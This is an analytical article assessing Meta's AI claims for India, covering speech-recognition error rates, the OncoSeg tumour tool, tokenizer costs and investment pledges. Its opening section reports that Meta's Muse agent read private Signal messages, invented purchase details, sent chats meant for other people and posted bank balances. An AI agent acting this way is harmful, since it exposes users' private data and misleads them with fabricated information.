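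People were also willing to let it spend their money. Zuckerberg said that demand was so high that he had to ask Stripe to raise its credit limits. Besides shopping, they mostly connected it to their email and calendars. He took this as a sign that they trusted its security, but many had presumably clicked "accept" without thinking about security.

Reviewers disagreed about the agent. Radochia (2026), in *I tried Meta Muse for a week*, found it "actually pretty good" and easy to start using, and recommended it as the first stop for people new to AI. His colleague Grush (2026), in *4 major reasons you won’t catch me using Meta’s Muse*, liked the idea of an AI that works quietly in the background but refused to use this one, because more independence gives an agent more chances to make mistakes and cause security problems. Both can be right, since most users should expect a week without disaster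 even if the agent occasionally does something terrible.

### Messages meant for somebody else

In November it emerged that the agent had been behaving strangely with Meta's own employees. One of them got a reminder on her personal phone to answer a message her sister had sent on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, according to Ma (2026), in *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation.'* Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but once a device has decrypted it, other software with enough access to the device can read it. The agent may have classified this as the kind of helpful reminder it was supposed to give.

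Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reviewed internal posts describing worse problems. The agent had given people made-up information about purchases and sent them chats that seemed meant for others. Employees worried that it was mixing up people's accounts. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, it had also posted bank balances. Meta called these isolated incidents.

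The stray chats may have been other users' real conversations, or the model may have invented them, as it invented the purchases. The recipient can't easily tell which, because an invented message from a stranger looks just like a leaked one, but Meta can tell from its records. A leak would be worse than the embarrassment of an invented chat, because it would mean that the separate machines had failed to keep users' data apart, and Meta built the product around that isolation.

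Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, is leading an investigation by several states into the agent. Singh (2026) reports in *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta’s Muse AI agent* that the investigation concerns claims that the agent profiled users and showed them other people's data, including bank balances. Knudsen may be able to get records that would show whether the claims are true.

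## Do the Indian examples in the speech hold up?

The Muse agent did not exist when Wang spoke in Delhi, so he supported his case with AI that people in India were already using. Outsiders have tested one of his examples, Meta's speech recogniser, on tens of thousands of Indian speakers, and the developers of the tumour tool have published their results. For the other examples, Wang described what the technology does but not how well it works.

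### Speech recognition in 1,600 languages

On 10 November 2025, Meta released its Omnilingual speech models, which anyone can download. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models ranging from 300 million parameters, small enough for a low-power device, to 7 billion.

The researchers trained the models in two stages. The first used 4.3 million hours of recordings without transcripts, which would take about 490 years to play. Software hid short stretches of each recording, and the model had to pick each missing stretch from a set that included 100 wrong ones. This taught the model a good deal about how speech sounds follow one another. In the second stage, the researchers added a decoder, which turns sounds into letters, and trained the whole system on recordings with transcripts. They give a total of 120,710 hours for this stage, though the rows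 of their table add up to 177,700.

Most of the transcribed speech came from existing collections, but Meta also paid for 3,350 hours of new recordings in 348 languages. It planned to record ten native speakers of each language for an hour each. They answered questions such as whether it is better to have a few close friends or many casual acquaintances, and could wander off the subject. One speaker started by imagining life as a bird and went on to describe how the local birds nest.

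Keren and colleagues measure accuracy by the character error rate. They count the characters that the model gets wrong, leaves out or adds, and divide by the number of characters in the correct transcript. If a sentence has 100 characters and the model makes 12 such mistakes, the rate is 12%.

The largest model had a character error rate of 10% or less in 1,237 of the 1,570 languages in the main comparison (78%). The error rate depends heavily on how much transcribed speech a language has. Of the 249 languages with more than 50 hours, 236 met the 10% standard. Of the 546 with less than ten hours, only 195 did, and the average error rate in that group was 18%. Wang's statement that the models "recognise speech across more than 1,600 languages" is therefore accurate, but for several hundred of those languages the model gets roughly one character in six wrong.

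The test recordings are also easier to transcribe than everyday speech. For most of the languages, the results depend largely on MMS-Lab, a collection of clear recordings with only a handful of speakers per language. In one experiment, a version of the model got 2.9% of characters wrong on MMS-Lab and 20.3% on Meta's new recordings of people talking freely. The two collections cover different languages, which accounts for some of the gap, and Keren and colleagues caution against comparing them directly. But a farmer speaking into a phone beside a road will sound more like Meta's new recordings than like MMS-Lab.

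### How does it learn a language from a few samples?

Wang said the models can adapt to a new language "with just a few audio samples". He did not mention that each sample also needs a transcript.

To teach the model this skill, the researchers repeatedly showed it several recordings in one language with their transcripts, then gave it another recording in the same language to transcribe. After enough practice in enough languages, the model learns to pick up a language's spelling from the examples in front of it. Someone who speaks a language Meta never included can then supply a few examples of their own without having to retrain the model.

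Keren and colleagues tested this on 32 languages left out of training. Without examples, the better of two ordinary models got 26.3% of characters wrong. The error rate fell to 17.6% with five examples and 14.4% with ten.

German was one of the languages they left out, and one German recording shows how the examples help the model. The speaker said "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next"). An ordinary model transcribed this as "vas comt als nekstes", which has six errors in 22 characters, or 27%. The model with examples produced "was komt als nächstes", with one error, or about 5%. The ordinary model's transcript matched the sounds well enough but didn't follow German spelling.

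Wang's claim about new languages is also accurate, as long as somebody can write the language down. A transcript with one wrong character in seven would be good enough to search an archive of folk tales for a name, but not for a doctor's notes.

### How well does it understand Indian speakers?

Meta's paper groups its results by language family. The model had an average character error rate of 7.3% in 22 Dravidian languages, the family that includes Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam, and it met the 10% standard in 18 of them. The average for 209 Indo-European languages was 9.1%, but that family includes English as well as Hindi and Bengali, so the average is weak evidence of the model's accuracy in Indian languages.

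*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, which Indian researchers built from 536 hours of unscripted phone conversations in 15 Indian languages, collected from 36,691 people. According to The Mainstream's *Global AI systems face challenges understanding Indian languages and dialects* (2026), the benchmark's first results came out as the Delhi summit opened, three days before Wang's keynote.

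Bhogale and colleagues count wrong words instead of wrong characters, and one wrong letter is enough to make a word wrong. Suppose the 100-character sentence has 20 words of five letters each. Twelve wrong letters could spoil as few as three words, for a word error rate of 15%, or as many as 12, for a rate of 60%. Their figures will therefore look worse than Meta's even when the transcripts are equally good. It is fairer to compare Meta's largest model with other models that took the same test, such as IndicConformer, an open model from the Indian research group AI4Bharat, and the Indian company Sarvam's commercial system:

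| Word error rate (%) | Omnilingual, 7 billion | IndicConformer | Sarvam Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 13.7 | 8.2 | 5.0 |
| Bengali | 22.8 | 10.7 | 6.1 |
| Marathi | 26.3 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Bhojpuri | 31.4 | 35.4 | 20.9 |
| Kannada | 39.2 | 21.4 | 16.3 |
| Tamil | 43.1 | 19.9 | 14.2 |
| Telugu | 50.7 | 23.7 | 18.2 |
| Odia | 72.6 | 14.4 | 14.0 |

Bhogale and colleagues treat 20% as a rough limit for practical use. Meta's model stayed under it in Hindi and Urdu and exceeded it in the other 13 languages. Bhogale and colleagues class the Omnilingual models as "inadequate" and recommend substantial retraining before wide deployment. The Odia result is so bad that it may have a cause other than ordinary recognition errors. Keren and colleagues found that their models sometimes write a language in the wrong script, which would make nearly every word wrong.

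AI4Bharat helped create the benchmark, so it was partly evaluating its own model, IndicConformer. In four of the languages, including Odia, people made the transcripts by correcting IndicConformer's drafts, which may have helped its score. But Sarvam's system did just as well in Odia. In Tamil, where the drafts came from different software, IndicConformer still made fewer than half as many errors as Meta's model.

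A second Indian test gave a similar result. Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Vaani Benchmark V1.0*, asked 1,062 people from 102 districts to describe pictures, and used the Hindi recordings to compare ten systems. Omnilingual's 1-billion-parameter version came ninth, with 32.2% of words wrong. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 19.0%, and IndicConformer had 20.0%. Three people transcribed each recording independently, because Hindi speakers often spell the same word in different ways. Accepting any of the three versions lowered the Omnilingual model's error rate to 25.6%, but it still came ninth. Its size probably doesn't explain the low ranking, since the smaller version was only slightly worse than the largest one in Hindi on the Voice of India test.

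It beat only OpenAI's Whisper, the main comparison in Meta's own paper. Keren and colleagues report that their largest model did better than Whisper in 65 of 81 languages. That may well be right, but a developer in India has better options than either model.

Medical speech is even harder to recognise. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (2025) compared eight speech recognisers on clinical speech in India. Omnilingual got 44% of Hindi words and 59% of English words wrong. Whisper did much worse in Hindi but better in English.

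Indian languages are also difficult for speech recognisers other than Meta's. *SraVaani 1.0* (2026) introduced a new Indian recogniser in August and compared it with three others, though not with Meta's Omnilingual. Even the best of the four got 14% of words wrong in Hindi and 26% in Tamil, averaged over several collections of recordings.

Omnilingual seems most useful for languages that other developers have neglected. More than 500 of its languages had never had a speech recogniser. Even in the Voice of India test, it beat IndicConformer in Bhojpuri and Chhattisgarhi, which most developers treat as varieties of Hindi if they cover them at all. It is probably the wrong choice for Tamil or Telugu speakers.

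### How far away is live translation?

Wang then imagined real-time voice translation for "every spoken language on Earth" within a few years. Such a system usually has to recognise the words, translate them, and speak the result. If each step preserves the meaning of 90% of sentences, only about 73% will keep their meaning through all three.

Keren and colleagues adapted their model to the second step by training it to translate speech into English text. They scored it with BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how many short runs of words a translation shares with a human one. The largest version averaged 20.8 over 101 languages. On the 81 languages that Whisper also covers, it scored 23.5, against Whisper's 17.9. An older Meta system built for translation scored slightly higher on both sets.

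Languages missing from the training data are a bigger problem. *Omnilingual SONAR* (2026) describes another system that can translate speech into English. When its developers trained a version without Marathi, which tens of millions of people speak, the translation score for Marathi fell from 19.8 to 7.2. The developers had chosen to leave out languages with close relatives in the training data, so a language without such relatives would probably do worse.

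The last step, reading text aloud, is further along. *OmniVoice* (2026) presents a system for this and tests it in 102 languages. In many languages with less than ten hours of training data, a speech recogniser got fewer than 5% of characters wrong when transcribing the artificial voice.

A live system also has to start talking before the speaker has finished. In Hindi the verb usually comes at the end of the sentence, so a system translating into English has to wait for the verb or guess it. Waiting makes conversation awkward, and if the guess is wrong, the listener hears a correction.

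Live translation already works passably between some widely spoken languages, and Wang's forecast is reasonable for perhaps a hundred. But Omnilingual recognises less than a quarter of the world's about 7,000 languages, and Meta included only languages with an established writing system. Translating every language on Earth within a few years would require a way to handle languages that people rarely or never write.

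### SAM 3 and the "billions of natural images"

Wang's medical example uses SAM 3, which Meta Superintelligence Labs released in November 2025. It does segmentation, which means identifying the pixels in an image that belong to an object. Radiotherapy depends on this because a doctor planning treatment has to outline both the tumour and the surrounding healthy organs that the radiation should avoid.

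Carion, Gustafson and colleagues explain in *SAM 3* (2025) that earlier versions needed a click or a box for each object. SAM 3 also accepts a short phrase such as "yellow school bus" and outlines every matching object in the picture. *The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family* (2025) gives the example "segment all ripe apples", which requires the model to connect the word "ripe" with how the apples look.

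The model estimates how likely the picture is to contain what the user asked for and how well each candidate outline matches it, then multiplies the two numbers. Suppose the user asks for apples and a red ball matches with a score of 0.9. If the model estimates only a 20% chance that the picture contains an apple, the ball's final score is 0.18 and the model will probably leave it out.

Wang described SAM 3 as "trained on billions of natural images", meaning ordinary pictures as opposed to medical scans. This is true of the first stage of training, in which Carion and colleagues trained the parts of the model that interpret images and words on 5.4 billion captioned pictures. But captions don't show where an object ends, so the model learned to outline objects, the skill Wang was talking about, from far fewer pictures. The main high-quality set has 5.2 million, about one for every thousand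 in the first stage. The largest set, which software labelled without human help, has 39.4 million.

That training doesn't automatically carry over to hospitals. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that SAM 3 struggles with medical terms unless someone trains it further, though they found that a small amount of human-labelled data improves it quickly. In *Comparing SAM 2 and SAM 3 for Zero-Shot Segmentation*, Chakrabarty and Soni (2026) describe the behaviour of such models on medical data as "insufficiently characterized". Wang was right to credit the researchers in India as well as Meta's model, because the researchers did the further training.

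### What Ashoka's researchers built

OncoSeg comes from Ashish Makani and Anurag Agrawal of Ashoka University and Anjali Agrawal of the company Teleradsol. According to their paper, *Onco-Seg*, they trained it on 98,154 cases from 35 public datasets, including CT and MRI scans, X-rays and ultrasound images. They rented four gaming graphics cards for the training.

They could do this cheaply because they left most of SAM 3 unchanged. They used low-rank adaptation, which keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them. Much of a model consists of large tables of numbers. Fully retraining a table with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns means adjusting about a million entries. Low-rank adaptation builds the correction by multiplying two thin tables, one with 16 columns and the other with 16 rows, which together have 32,768 entries, about 3% as many. In OncoSeg the researchers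 trained about 42 million numbers, or 5% of the model.

They measured the results with the Dice score, which compares the model's outline with an expert's. The score is twice the number of pixels the outlines share, divided by the sum of their pixel counts. If one outline covers 100 pixels, the other covers 90 and they share 80, the score is 160/190, or 0.84. A perfect match scores 1, and two outlines that don't overlap score 0.

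OncoSeg's scores on 12 test sets range from 0.215 to 0.752. It did best on breast ultrasound, though it outlined harmless lumps (0.807) better than cancers (0.638), whose edges are more irregular. It also did fairly well on growths in the bowel (0.714) and marks on the skin (0.680). On liver CT scans it scored 0.641, while an older program that other researchers had trained only for that task scored roughly 0.70. OncoSeg may even have had an advantage in this comparison, because its training data included a set of liver scans from the same collection as the test.

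OncoSeg's scores were much lower for many dangerous cancers. It scored 0.264 on lung nodules, half of which were under about 6 millimetres across, and 0.239 on the pancreas. The pancreas scores also varied greatly from scan to scan, so OncoSeg probably outlined some quite well and missed many others almost completely.

Wang also said that OncoSeg outlines the organs at risk. It scored 0.303 on the test closest to this task, with 13 organs in the abdomen. Two outlines of 100 pixels each would get about that score if they shared only 30. A radiotherapy team would have to redraw most of those organs, which could easily take as long as starting from scratch.

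### Does it turn hours into seconds?

Wang said that OncoSeg can help doctors do "in seconds what it takes hours to do manually". The developers gave both figures, but for different tasks.

According to the project's website, *Onco-Seg*, outlining more than 30 organs by hand takes two to four hours per patient, and outlining one liver takes several minutes. Makani and colleagues report that the software responds to a click on a single suspicious spot in less than half a second, but needs two to five minutes to outline more than 30 organs. It therefore cuts minutes to less than a second for one organ, or hours to minutes for a full plan. Wang combined the manual time for a full plan with the software's time for one organ.

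These times also exclude the time a doctor needs to review and correct every outline. On their website, the developers claim "80-90% time savings" for radiotherapy, which would cut two to four hours of work per patient to between 12 and 48 minutes. That would be a great help in a country short of cancer specialists, but the developers haven't backed the claim with a trial in which doctors did the job with and without the software. They are more careful in the preprint, where they write that any gain depends on how accurate the outlines are and how well the software fits into a hospital's routine.

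The website also describes OncoSeg as "Clinical Deployment Ready". The preprint calls it a research tool that is "not cleared for clinical use", and says hospitals would need ethical approval, new studies and perhaps regulators' permission before using it. Wang's claim that it "can help" radiologists therefore describes what it might do one day. He didn't claim that any hospitals were using it, but many listeners must have assumed that some were, because he offered it as proof that people were "getting value" from Meta's AI "right here, right now".

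OncoSeg is impressive for three people with four graphics cards, and they have published its weak results along with its strong ones. Wang described it less accurately than any of his other examples with public results.

### I-Stem and AgriPoint

Of Wang's Indian examples, I-Stem's tools for disabled people have the most obvious human benefit. The tools convert textbooks and, according to the transcript in Digital Watch, give career advice adapted to a person's disability. Wang didn't say how many people use them, or how many users had passed an exam or found a job.

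His figure of more than 20 million people shut out of education, jobs and digital services is also doubtful. India's 2011 census counted about 27 million disabled people. Wang's figure would make sense as a cautious count of all disabled Indians, but some of them study, work and use phones.

Converting a textbook is harder than reading its words aloud. The software has to recognise the print, work out the order of the columns, and describe diagrams and formulas. Suppose a maths book prints 6 + 4 above a line and 2 below it, which equals 5. If the software turns this into "six plus four over two", a student may hear it as 6 + 4/2, which is 8. A blind student can't check the printed page, so a textbook that is 98% right can still be a serious problem if nobody knows where the errors are.

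A voice-operated service also depends on how accurately it recognises its users' speech. Going by the error rates in the table above, Meta's recogniser would work much better for a Hindi speaker than for a Telugu speaker. That matters only if I-Stem uses Meta's recogniser, and Wang didn't say whether it does.

Wang spent only half a sentence on AgriPoint's leaf-outlining tool, but what he described is technically plausible. SAM 3 handles everyday words like "leaf" well, and once software has the outline, it can count the discoloured pixels inside. If a leaf covers 10,000 pixels and 1,500 of them are brown, 15% of the leaf is damaged.

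A farmer also needs to know why the leaf is brown, since the remedy for a fungus won't help a plant that lacks potassium, and an outline doesn't show the cause. The names of crop diseases are specialised terms, like the medical ones that SAM 3 struggles with, so AgriPoint would need further training or a second model to tell the diseases apart. Wang didn't claim that AgriPoint diagnoses disease, so his description may be accurate, but it covers only one step of what a farmer needs. He reported no test of AgriPoint's accuracy and no effect on anyone's harvest.

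### Reels, WhatsApp and the ten languages

The automatic translation of Reels uses the same steps as live translation, but the software can work on a finished recording, so it doesn't have to keep up with a speaker. Meta launched it for English and Spanish in August 2025 and added Hindi and Portuguese that October. Wang said that creators use it to translate Reels "into the language of the person watching", which is true only if Meta supports the viewer's language. He didn't say how often the translations are wrong. Creators would struggle to find out, because someone who needs a Tamil translation usually can't check it. Errors could matter more in a video giving advice about medicines than in a cooking video.

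Wang said small businesses on WhatsApp create agents "in 10 minutes on their phones". A shopkeeper can plausibly do this by entering a list of products, prices and opening hours for a language model to use in its answers. But Wang gave no figure for how well the agent serves customers once it is set up. Suppose someone asks a sari shop whether a blue sari will arrive before a wedding on Friday. The agent can repeat the shop's delivery policy, but to answer properly it needs current information about the shop's stock and any courier delays. If it promises Friday and the sari comes on Monday, the shop has to deal with the angry customer.

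He also claimed that Meta's ad-making tools let small businesses find customers far more efficiently than before. Meta sells the advertising space, so it has an interest in saying so. Wang cited no test of the claim, though Meta could run one fairly easily by giving the tools to a random half of a group of similar businesses and comparing what each half spent per new customer.

The last example is a contribution of datasets in ten major Indian languages to the government's AIKosh platform, for developers to use as raw material. How much they help depends on details Wang left out, such as whether they contain text or speech, how large they are, and what the licence allows. The datasets also don't show how well the Muse models handle those languages.

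More data should help. In Meta's own results, 95% of the languages with more than 50 hours of transcribed speech met the 10% standard, compared with 36% of those with less than ten hours. This suggests that an extra hour would help most in a small language, but Meta chose major ones, for which others have already collected a lot of speech. India's constitution lists 22 languages, and the Indian project behind the Vaani benchmark is collecting natural speech in more than 100 languages from the subcontinent. Major languages still need recordings of how people actually talk, though, since Meta's recogniser got half the words wrong in Telugu phone calls.

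### Open models and Meta's own services

Wang's examples depend on Meta in different ways. Anyone can download SAM 3 and the Omnilingual models, so OncoSeg would keep working if Meta lost interest in India. AgriPoint probably would too, if it uses a version of SAM. Reels translation and the WhatsApp agents run on Meta's own services. Meta can change their prices or switch them off, and it decides what rival companies' chatbots may do on WhatsApp.

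None of these examples is a personal superintelligence. I-Stem's career advice takes some account of the person's circumstances, but I-Stem built it. Meta's speech and image models do quite different work from the Muse models that followed.

The examples support open weights better than they support Wang's vision. Ashoka's researchers needed SAM 3's weights to train their correction, and could then share the result. They couldn't have done this with Muse Spark or Muse Wonder, which are closed.

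## What have India and the Global South received since the speech?

Wang told his audience in Delhi that he wanted AI to serve them no matter "what language you speak, or what culture you're a part of", according to The Morung Express. Since then, Meta has brought several AI products to India, but not the Muse agent, the product closest to the AI he described.

### The waiting list

Meta intends the agent for the billions of people who use its services (Deccan Chronicle, *Meta Launches Muse, Agent That Can Access Other Apps To Send Emails*, 2026). After the American launch, Meta opened it in Canada, Japan and Singapore (Free Press Journal, *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped*). It reached Britain in late November (Hutchinson, *Meta expands Muse to the U.K*, 2026), and Meta announced the European Union launch on 7 December (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). None of these places is in the Global South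 as the summit used the term.

Indians who try to sign up join a waiting list. In October some of them noticed a Muse icon when they went to share a Reel on Instagram, but Kapoor (2026), in *Meta Muse not available in India*, found that it led only to the message "not available in your country". Free Press Journal reports that some people got in with a VPN, which makes a device appear to be in another country, and kept their access in India after they turned it off. Using a VPN this way breaks Meta's terms, and they could lose their Meta accounts. Their continued access suggests that the agent works in India and that Meta is holding it back for some other reason, such as regulation or a shortage of computing power.

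The same article gives prices that *The Hindu* had spotted but Meta has not confirmed: ₹1,799 a month for the cheaper paid plan and ₹8,999 for the other. These are slightly below the American prices of $20 and $100 at the exchange rate, but a year of the cheaper plan would cost about 8% of economic output per person in India, compared with about 0.3% in America. OpenAI introduced a cheaper ChatGPT plan in India at ₹399 a month in 2025 and later gave it away for a year. The comparison is a little unfair to Meta, because a chatbot costs less to run than an agent with its own virtual machine. The Muse agent also has a free version, which most Indians would presumably use.

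### What Indians can already use

Muse Spark, the model behind the first version of the agent, reached India in May, about a month after its release. It replaced an older Llama model in the Meta AI app, according to The Mainstream's *Meta rolls out Muse Spark AI model in India*. At first Indians got only its voice conversations. Meta promised to add shopping and Live AI, which answers questions about whatever the phone's camera is pointed at, later in the year. It also promised to bring the model to WhatsApp and Instagram in India soon. Lakshmi reported in *Meta AI is rolling out Muse Spark across its apps* that it could speak Hindi and Bengali. The assistant is free, as *Life After Llama* notes.

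Meta AI had already been available in Hindi since July 2024, when Meta also extended the assistant to Cameroon and six Latin American countries, according to *Meta AI Available in Hindi* (Gupta, 2024). For the rest of the Global South, the best evidence about Muse Spark is Meta's statement in May that the model was "reaching billions of people across our apps". If that is literally true, many of those people must live in poorer countries, because rich countries have only about 1.4 billion inhabitants in total.

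Meta's AI glasses also reached India before the speech, going on sale in May 2025 from ₹29,900 (Meta, 2025). Meta's Indian site has since listed them from ₹22,400, and the second generation costs ₹39,900 (Somatirtha, *Meta’s New Ray-Ban AI Glasses Launch in India*). In October 2025 Meta added full Hindi support, using tools from the Indian company Sarvam (Meta, 2025). It was also testing a way to pay up to ₹1,000 by looking at a shop's QR code and speaking. That feature uses India's own instant payment system and is a better example of AI designed for Indian conditions than most of what Meta has launched there since.

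Progress with the glasses has been slower in 2026. Meta put Muse Spark on them first in the United States and Canada, and has promised Indian wearers the Muse agent only "in the coming months". Gupta (2026), in *Meta unveils $1,299 VR glasses, camera-free AI glasses and Muse Charm*, reported that Meta announced no Indian launch when it presented new glasses and a pocket device called Muse Charm in September. Gujarat's state government had planned a trial of the Ray-Ban glasses, but in June the plan was still only a statement of intent, and lawyers were worried about cameras that run all day and data that Meta processes abroad, according to Sina's *印度Meta AI眼镜试点遇合规难题，跨境数据采集引法律争议* (2026).

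Indian businesses have received more than Indian consumers. In July, Meta launched its Business Agent for them on WhatsApp, along with new ways for users to find businesses in the app (India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026)). Indian users can talk to a shop's agent on WhatsApp, but they can't yet have their own Muse agent deal with it for them.

### Why do models do worse in some languages?

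A language model learns from the text its developer can collect, and most of that text is in a few languages. Many developers use Common Crawl, a huge public archive of the web. More than 40% of its pages are in English and about 0.2% are in Hindi, although more than 500 million Indians gave Hindi as their mother tongue in the 2011 census. Many Indians write online in English, or type Hindi in the Latin alphabet with their own spellings.

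The shortage is less damaging than it looks from these numbers because a model can carry over much of what it learns from one language to another. A model trained on English text about photosynthesis, and on enough Hindi to connect the two languages, can explain photosynthesis in Hindi. It can't carry over things that nobody wrote about in English, such as the rules of a village festival or how a Tamil speaker politely refuses an invitation. If it was trained on very little text in a language, it may not even understand a question in it.

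In *IrokoBench* (2025), David Adelani and colleagues tested language models on reasoning, mathematics and general knowledge in 17 African languages. The models did much worse in these languages than in English or French. The best open model in the study, from Google, reached only 63% of the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Large models trained mainly on English, including Meta's Llama 3.1, did better when the researchers first translated the questions into English. Some of their errors had therefore come from poor comprehension of the language rather than a lack of knowledge.

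### The same sentence at a higher price

A model processes text as tokens rather than letters. Developers usually choose the tokens with a program that starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merges the most common pair. After many thousands of merges, a common English word is a single token. If the program is given little Telugu text, it makes few Telugu merges, and Telugu words stay in fragments. Indian scripts also start at a disadvantage because each character takes three bytes, compared with one for a Latin letter. "Namaste" takes seven bytes in Latin letters and 18 in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi.

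OpenAI showed how much this matters in 2024, when it published token counts for one short greeting under its old method and a new one that had seen more of the world's languages:

| Language | Tokens, old method | Tokens, new method | New count relative to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 |
| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 1.3 |
| Gujarati | 145 | 33 | 1.4 |
| Tamil | 116 | 35 | 1.5 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 1.9 |

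Developers pay by the token, so under the old method a Telugu speaker's greeting cost almost six times as much as an English speaker's. It also took longer to process and used more of the limited amount of text the model can consider at once. The new method required a bigger vocabulary but removed most of the gap, so much of this disadvantage comes from a choice that developers made and can fix.

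The remaining gap would matter to users of the Muse agent, whose cheaper paid plan reportedly includes 500 million tokens a week. If Telugu also took 1.9 times as many tokens as English in Muse models, that allowance would cover only as much text in Telugu as about 267 million tokens would in English. The difference would be smaller in practice, because an agent working for a Telugu speaker would still read many web pages in English.

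### Testing what a model knows about India

The easiest way to make an Indian test is to translate an American one, but the Hindi version still has questions about American law. In *Global MMLU* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28% of the questions in a popular test of general knowledge required knowledge specific to a culture, and that about 85% of the questions requiring geographical knowledge were about North America or Europe. A model could therefore score well in Hindi while knowing very little about India.

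AI4Bharat's benchmark MILU has about 80,000 questions in 11 Indian languages, and many of the questions come from regional and state examinations. GPT-4o did best, answering about 74% of the questions correctly. Models generally did better in science and mathematics than in law, government and the arts, where the answers depend more on the country.

Exam questions miss much of everyday culture. For IndQA, a benchmark OpenAI released in November 2025, 261 Indian experts wrote 2,278 questions in 12 languages, on subjects from food to architecture. They also listed the points a good answer should contain, and models are scored on how many they cover. GPT-5, the best model at the time, scored about 35%. OpenAI had kept only questions that most of its strongest models got wrong, so the score doesn't show how well GPT-5 would answer ordinary Indian questions. The result is also a year old, and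 newer models have probably improved on it.

Nobody appears to have published results for any Muse model on these tests, or on any other benchmark of Indian or African languages. Meta's claims for Muse rest on programming, office work, science and memory. The closest thing to a language result is for Muse Voice Transcribe, a speech recogniser that Meta launched in September with support for five Indian languages. According to Prokerala's *Meta launches 'Muse Voice Transcribe' with native support for five Indian languages* (2026), it can handle speakers who switch languages mid-conversation, as many Indians do, and waits longer before transcribing a difficult word. Meta said it ranked first on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for live transcription. That overall ranking doesn't show how many Tamil words it gets wrong, which Indian developers need to know given the Omnilingual models' results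 on Indian phone calls. They could find out by running the new model on the same recordings.

### What open weights let a developer change

Sarvam adapted Meta's Llama 2 in 2023. It added about 16,000 tokens to the model's vocabulary of 32,000 so that Hindi words would break into fewer pieces, then trained the model further on Hindi text. The resulting model, OpenHathi, was cheaper to run in Hindi than Llama 2. AI4Bharat then trained OpenHathi to follow instructions, without having to ask Meta or Sarvam for permission.

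A developer who rents a closed model can give it instructions in Tamil and local documents to consult, and can sometimes pay its maker to train it on examples. The developer can't change its tokenizer or run it in a clinic that has no internet connection. But closed models are often better before any customization, and someone who only wants a good answer in Hindi may not care who controls the weights.

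Indian developers no longer depend on Meta for open models. Sarvam has built on weights from the French company Mistral and on Google's Gemma. It also trained two models from scratch, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, presented them at the Delhi summit, and released them with open weights the following month. The larger one uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, so it takes relatively little computing power to run. BharatGen, a publicly funded group led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, presented a 17-billion-parameter model for India's 22 official languages at the same summit.

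These models, including their tokens, were designed for Indian languages from the start. They are probably well behind the best American and Chinese models at hard reasoning and long tasks, because their developers had much less computing power. Sarvam's advantage is clearest in speech, where its commercial system made far fewer errors than Meta's on Indian phone calls. Meta chose to use Sarvam's tools for Hindi on its glasses, which suggests that it saw some value in local expertise. Indian developers can also adapt Muse Glimmer, Meta's small open model.

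### Who is paying for the four building blocks?

Wang asked governments and companies to secure talent, energy, data and computing power together. Meta's best-known contribution in India predates the speech. In August 2025 it announced a joint venture with the conglomerate Reliance Industries to sell Indian companies AI tools built on Llama. The partners committed ₹855 crore, about $100 million, with Reliance taking 70% and Meta 30%. Meta's share is about $30 million, and it now spends roughly that much on capital investment every two hours.

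Meta put money into the venture, but its main contribution was its models. It has since moved its best work to the closed Muse models. The venture could adapt Muse Glimmer, which would be weaker. Meta could instead give it special access to a better model, but the venture's customers would then depend on Meta in a way that a company with its own copy of Llama does not.

Others have promised far more for computing and energy. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* reports that Google promised more undersea cables, in addition to its $15 billion for an AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and that OpenAI agreed to use data centres run by Tata Consultancy Services. During the summit, Reliance said it would invest about $110 billion in AI and its infrastructure over seven years. The Adani group promised $100 billion by 2035 for data centres powered by renewable energy. These are pledges for years ahead, and companies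 often build less than they announce.

The Indian government has already made computing cheaper. Its AI mission offers developers access to about 38,000 specialised chips at a subsidised ₹65 an hour, less than a dollar, and the government said at the summit that it would add 20,000 more. A single American data centre can hold more chips than the whole Indian scheme. The government also awarded BharatGen about ₹989 crore, more than Meta and Reliance together put into their venture. Outlook India's *Can India Win the AI Race?* still found India behind the United States and China in key capabilities, despite its talent and startups.

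Meta's contribution has been more visible in data and training. Besides its datasets in ten languages, it joined the government in a 2024 programme to teach 100,000 young Indians to work with open models. The programme was useful to India and to Meta, which wanted developers to build on Llama.

### The declaration and the commitments

More than 85 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the summit's nonbinding declaration. Its seven principles include spreading AI resources more widely and making AI secure and trusted, but none specifically covers testing models in different languages. Amnesty International called the summit "largely irrelevant and ineffective" at advancing binding protections for people's rights.

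A separate set of voluntary promises by companies, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, came closer to Wang's wish. Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's technology minister, announced them on the day Wang spoke. The companies promised to share anonymous statistics on how people use AI, so that governments can plan for its effects on jobs, and to strengthen testing across languages and cultures, especially for the Global South. The announcement named Indian participants, including Sarvam and BharatGen, but referred to the foreign companies only as a group, so it doesn't show whether Meta signed.

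A company can keep the second promise, to "strengthen" its testing, without publishing anything. Suppose Meta tests Muse Spark in Telugu, finds that it often misunderstands questions about medicines, and releases it anyway without publishing the results. Meta would have done more testing, but Telugu speakers would be no better informed. A promise to publish error rates for each language before launch would be much easier to check, and the lack of such figures for Muse would break it.

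### Is India more than a market?

Global products have served India well in some respects. No Indian company could have spent what Meta spent on Muse Spark and then given the result away. Improvements made for everyone also help people who speak neglected languages. OpenAI's new tokenizer cut the cost of processing Gujarati by more than three-quarters, and Google's Gemini beat the Indian systems in the Vaani test of spoken Hindi. A student in Lucknow may reasonably prefer an excellent American AI tutor with good Hindi over a mediocre Indian one.

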